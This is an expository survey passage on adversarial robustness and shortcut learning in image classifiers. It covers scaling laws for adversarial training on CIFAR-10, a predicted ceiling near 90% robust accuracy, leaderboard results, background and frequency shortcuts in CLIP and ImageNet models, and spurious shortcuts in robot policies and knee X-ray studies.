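Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how far this approach can go in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They fitted formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its training data. To do this, they adversarially trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures. They also varied the pictures' quality, measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures. The FID ranged from 1.65 to 35.54, and a perfect generator would have an FID of 0.

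One of their formulas is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters on the right are fitted constants. L combines the loss on ordinary test pictures with the loss on attacked ones. The quality of the pictures enters through B and E, which the formula multiplies by powers of (1 + FID). E is the floor that remains when both N and D are unlimited. If only the dataset grows, the loss falls no further than A/N^α + E, so a network of fixed size eventually stops benefiting from more pictures.

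Training takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations. The constant is large partly because the attack on each training picture takes ten steps, which makes adversarial training about nine times as expensive as ordinary training. For a fixed number of operations C, the formula gives the lowest loss when

- N grows in proportion to C^0.48
- D grows in proportion to C^0.52

With ten times the computation, the best allocation is therefore about 3.0 times as many weights and 3.3 times as many images. Poor images shift this balance toward weights. For the generator with the highest FID, and so the poorest images, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 for weights and 0.27 for images, which means 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as many images.

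The law implied that the network that set the 2023 record, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on about three times as many images. It reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the record network.

With a larger budget, they trained a network on 500 million examples, counting repeats, and reached 73.7% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 93.7% standard accuracy. The data had one original image for every seven generated ones, so each original appeared about 1,250 times. Another network reached 71.7% robust accuracy without any originals in its training data, although the generator had learned from them.

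The law cannot separate the effect of new pictures from the effect of longer training. Nearly every picture appeared only once in the runs used to fit it, so a network trained on ten times as many pictures also received many more weight updates. Longer training alone can help. Wu and colleagues raised the AutoAttack accuracy of their larger transformer from 72.2% to 75.0% by training it for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000.

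### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 will level off near 90%, even with perfect training images and unlimited computation. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Based on the fitted exponents, that much computation would correspond to roughly 20 trillion training images.

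The ceiling depends on the form of the fitted law. For one generator, with an FID of 1.76, the formula above predicts a loss of 0.61 at 10^25 operations and a floor of 0.56. The simplest of their three fits, a power law with no floor, predicts a loss of 0.50 at the same budget, which is below the first formula's floor. Their best network used about 10^21 operations, too few to decide between the two fits.

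Picture quality matters about as much as scale in these predictions. Replacing the generator with a perfect one would lower the floor from 0.56 to 0.48, a bigger improvement than unlimited computation could bring after the first 10^25 operations. Under a third formula, the floor for perfect pictures is 0.52, so the size of the benefit is uncertain too.

A comparison with people gave some independent support for the ceiling. AutoAttack made the 73.7% network mislabel 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these 2,629 and got about 64% right on average. If people labelled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%.

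Some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of them as invalid, based on answers from the three people and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts pictures. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently turned one object into another. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this possibility with their basketball and soccer ball. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

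The match between the two figures near 90% is less impressive than it looks. People did about 25 points better on the unattacked versions of the same pictures but still mislabelled roughly one in ten. Those pictures account for about 3 of the 9.5 points that people lost. The attacks were also aimed at the network, so the study doesn't measure how well people would withstand attacks designed for them. The participants were three members of the research team, which is a small and unusual sample.

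### The best results

Two later results on CIFAR-10 are slightly higher, and one of them needed no additional training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modified networks that other researchers had already trained adversarially. For each channel, meaning the outputs of one filter, they calculated the mean and standard deviation σ over the training set. Then they inserted a step before each activation function:

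- if an output lies within ασ of the mean, replace it with the mean
- otherwise, leave it unchanged

They tried several values of α and kept the one that gave the best robust accuracy while preserving standard accuracy. Like thresholding black-and-white pixels in the Bernoulli model, the step erases small changes before they can add up. It raised the 73.7% network's AutoAttack accuracy to 75.3%.

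| Source | Dataset | ε | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Amini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Amini and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The last gain may come partly from the inserted step making adversarial examples harder to find. The step's output is constant near the mean, so gradient-based attacks get no useful signal there. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

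In July 2026, the two results of Amini and colleagues were still the highest that Bunzel found for these datasets in RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. However, other researchers reported a higher ImageNet result in 2024, after adversarially training a very large vision transformer on more than a billion web pictures. Its robust accuracy was about 71%, 11.4 points above the previous ImageNet record. The network was also much larger than its predecessors, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra pictures alone.

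The leaderboard provides little evidence about the effect of more data on ImageNet, because 29 of its 30 robust networks used no extra training images. The average standard accuracy of these networks still rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. New architectures and training methods must have produced nearly all of this improvement.

Robust networks still have lower standard accuracy than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust networks' standard accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The gap could come from a trade-off of the kind Tsipras and colleagues described, from too little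 data, or from imperfect training, and the leaderboard results are not enough to distinguish these causes.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Robustness to small perturbations doesn't protect against shortcuts that those perturbations leave intact, such as backgrounds. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied four ImageNet networks trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, and 17 others from RobustBench. It concluded that a robust network doesn't necessarily sort pictures into categories as people do.

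Early evidence suggested that networks trained on many more pictures rely less on shortcuts of this kind. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared people with networks trained on about one million to one billion pictures. The networks with the largest training sets classified distorted pictures much more accurately, and some matched or beat people on most of the tests. CLIP, a network that learns from web pictures and their captions, also came much closer than ordinary ImageNet networks to the human preference for shape over texture. But the networks still made mistakes on different pictures than people did, so similar accuracy didn't mean that they used the same rule.

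A larger training set can also introduce its own shortcuts. Qizhou Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, sorted photographs of animals by background. For each animal, they compared a background on which a CLIP model did well with one on which it did badly, such as snow and grass for polar bears. CLIP models with different architectures and training sets were all less accurate on the harder backgrounds. Networks trained on ImageNet, which has only about 1.3 million training pictures, were much less affected.

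Qizhou Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds because a CLIP model failed on them, which biases the comparison against CLIP, so the result doesn't show that CLIP models rely on backgrounds more in general. Older tests were biased against ImageNet networks because their designers looked for those networks' weaknesses. Larger CLIP models and better-selected training pictures reduced the loss of accuracy. It is unknown how many pictures of polar bears on grass the training sets contained, so the models may have lacked counterexamples or failed to learn from the ones they had.

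Other shortcuts are harder to see than a background. One can split a picture into spatial frequencies, which range from slow changes in brightness to fine detail. A network has a frequency shortcut if it can recognize a class from a few of these frequencies alone. Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-Trained Models Learn Shortcuts?*, found such shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers, even though these had been trained on more than a million ImageNet pictures.

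The frequency shortcuts mostly corresponded to textures. They helped on new test sets that preserved texture and hurt on drawings and other renditions that did not preserve it. The same shortcut can therefore cause a network to pass one distribution-shift test and fail another.

### Many models, many differences

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 36 networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It tests them on ImageNet images altered in ways that people can see but that leave the object recognizable. The alterations are semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the image, pasted-in objects, blur and similar damage, and artistic renditions. No limit ε bounds the size of these changes, so they mainly test how well a network handles a change of distribution.

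The attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled pictures that a network mislabels after the change. Averaged over all types of change, it followed

attack success rate = 55.5 − 3.16·log₁₀(number of training pictures)

in per cent. The formula gives 36% for 1.2 million pictures and 23% for 22 billion. At this rate, halving the 36% would take more than 500,000 times as many pictures. Tenfold growth in the number of weights went with a much larger drop, of 13.4 points.

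Even the small effect of data may be an overestimate, because networks with larger training sets also tended to have more weights (correlation 0.59). If that correlation holds on a logarithmic scale, and training set sizes varied 2.5 times as widely as network sizes on that scale, then network size alone would produce the entire slope of 3.16, even if extra images had no effect.

Some individual results suggest that the choice of training pictures affects robustness. The largest version of DINOv2, which learns without labels from about 142 million selected pictures, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two networks with about 155 times as much training data came close but did not match it. Most CLIP models did worse than the formula predicts for their training sets, and Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the quality of the web pictures is the reason.

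Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those with larger training sets were almost always more robust. This is better evidence for an effect of data than the trend over all 36 networks, which compares models of different sizes. But the larger sets came from different collections, selected by different methods, so they may also have been more varied. To isolate the number of pictures, one would have to repeat Dharmasiri and colleagues' experiment with random subsets of one of these collections, which few laboratories could afford at the scale of billions of pictures.

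### More pictures or more varied pictures

Research on robots separates the quantity of data from its variety more clearly. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied programs that choose a robot's movements from camera pictures and a written instruction. These programs learn from very large datasets that combine recordings from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues traced the programs' shortcuts to the low variety within each laboratory's recordings and the large differences between laboratories.

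Making a dataset larger doesn't by itself remove a shortcut. Suppose one laboratory films a robot lifting cups, always from the left, and another films a robot opening drawers, always from the right. Each contributes 1,000 recordings. The camera angle then predicts the task perfectly, so a program can ignore the instruction. If both laboratories make ten times as many recordings, they add 18,000 examples but no counterexamples. If the second laboratory instead films 100 of its original recordings from the left, 5% of the dataset contradicts the shortcut.

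Combining datasets can therefore create a shortcut that neither had. The camera angle never changes within each laboratory's recordings, so it predicts nothing until the datasets are combined and it becomes linked to the task. Xing and colleagues also found that altering existing recordings to add variety can reduce reliance on shortcuts. Their programs output movements rather than labels, so the size of the effect may not carry over to image classifiers, but the argument about counterexamples does.

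The kind of variety also matters. Zimmerli and colleagues further trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with geometric patterns laid over half of the pictures. The networks became more robust to patterns with new shapes, but not to patterns in new colours. Adding pictures with more shapes would presumably not have fixed this.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In medicine, a shortcut can be mistaken for a discovery. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) demonstrated this by training ResNet-18 networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, a task that should be impossible. The networks learned from more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which followed about 4,800 people, so there were far fewer than 25,000 independent examples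 of drinking habits.

Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans. Unlike accuracy, AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient who avoids beer than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would yield 0.5.

A knee contains no plausible sign of beer drinking, so the networks must have used other information about the patients in the X-rays. The clinic is a good candidate, because clinics may use different equipment and their patients may have different habits. Medical Independent lists differences in X-ray equipment among the misleading variables that such networks often rely on. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) had already pointed out a potential shortcut in predicting patient outcomes from X-rays.

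Even a moderate difference in drinking habits between clinics would make the shortcut useful. Suppose two clinics contribute equally many patients, and 30% avoid beer at one and 60% at the other. A network that recognizes only the clinic would predict beer avoidance with an AUC of 0.65. More X-rays from the same two clinics would only make the clinic easier to recognize, but adding X-rays from clinics where equipment and drinking habits are unrelated would weaken the shortcut.

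The study shows that a network can learn a shortcut from a dataset of this size when it has no legitimate rule to learn. It doesn't show what the network would do if the knee also contained useful information, as it does for arthritis. An advantage of Hill and colleagues' task is that any success reveals a shortcut, whereas a high score in diagnosing a real disease could come from a shortcut or a legitimate rule.

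One way to test whether a classifier relies on a shortcut is to hide the part of the image that a doctor would look at. *Mask of Truth* (2025) did this with chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. On the chest X-rays, convolutional networks still performed well enough without the relevant region to give strong evidence of shortcuts. The results for glaucoma, an eye disease, showed no such evidence. The paper warns that this doesn't prove the networks learned a sound rule, since a network can use the wrong feature within the right region.
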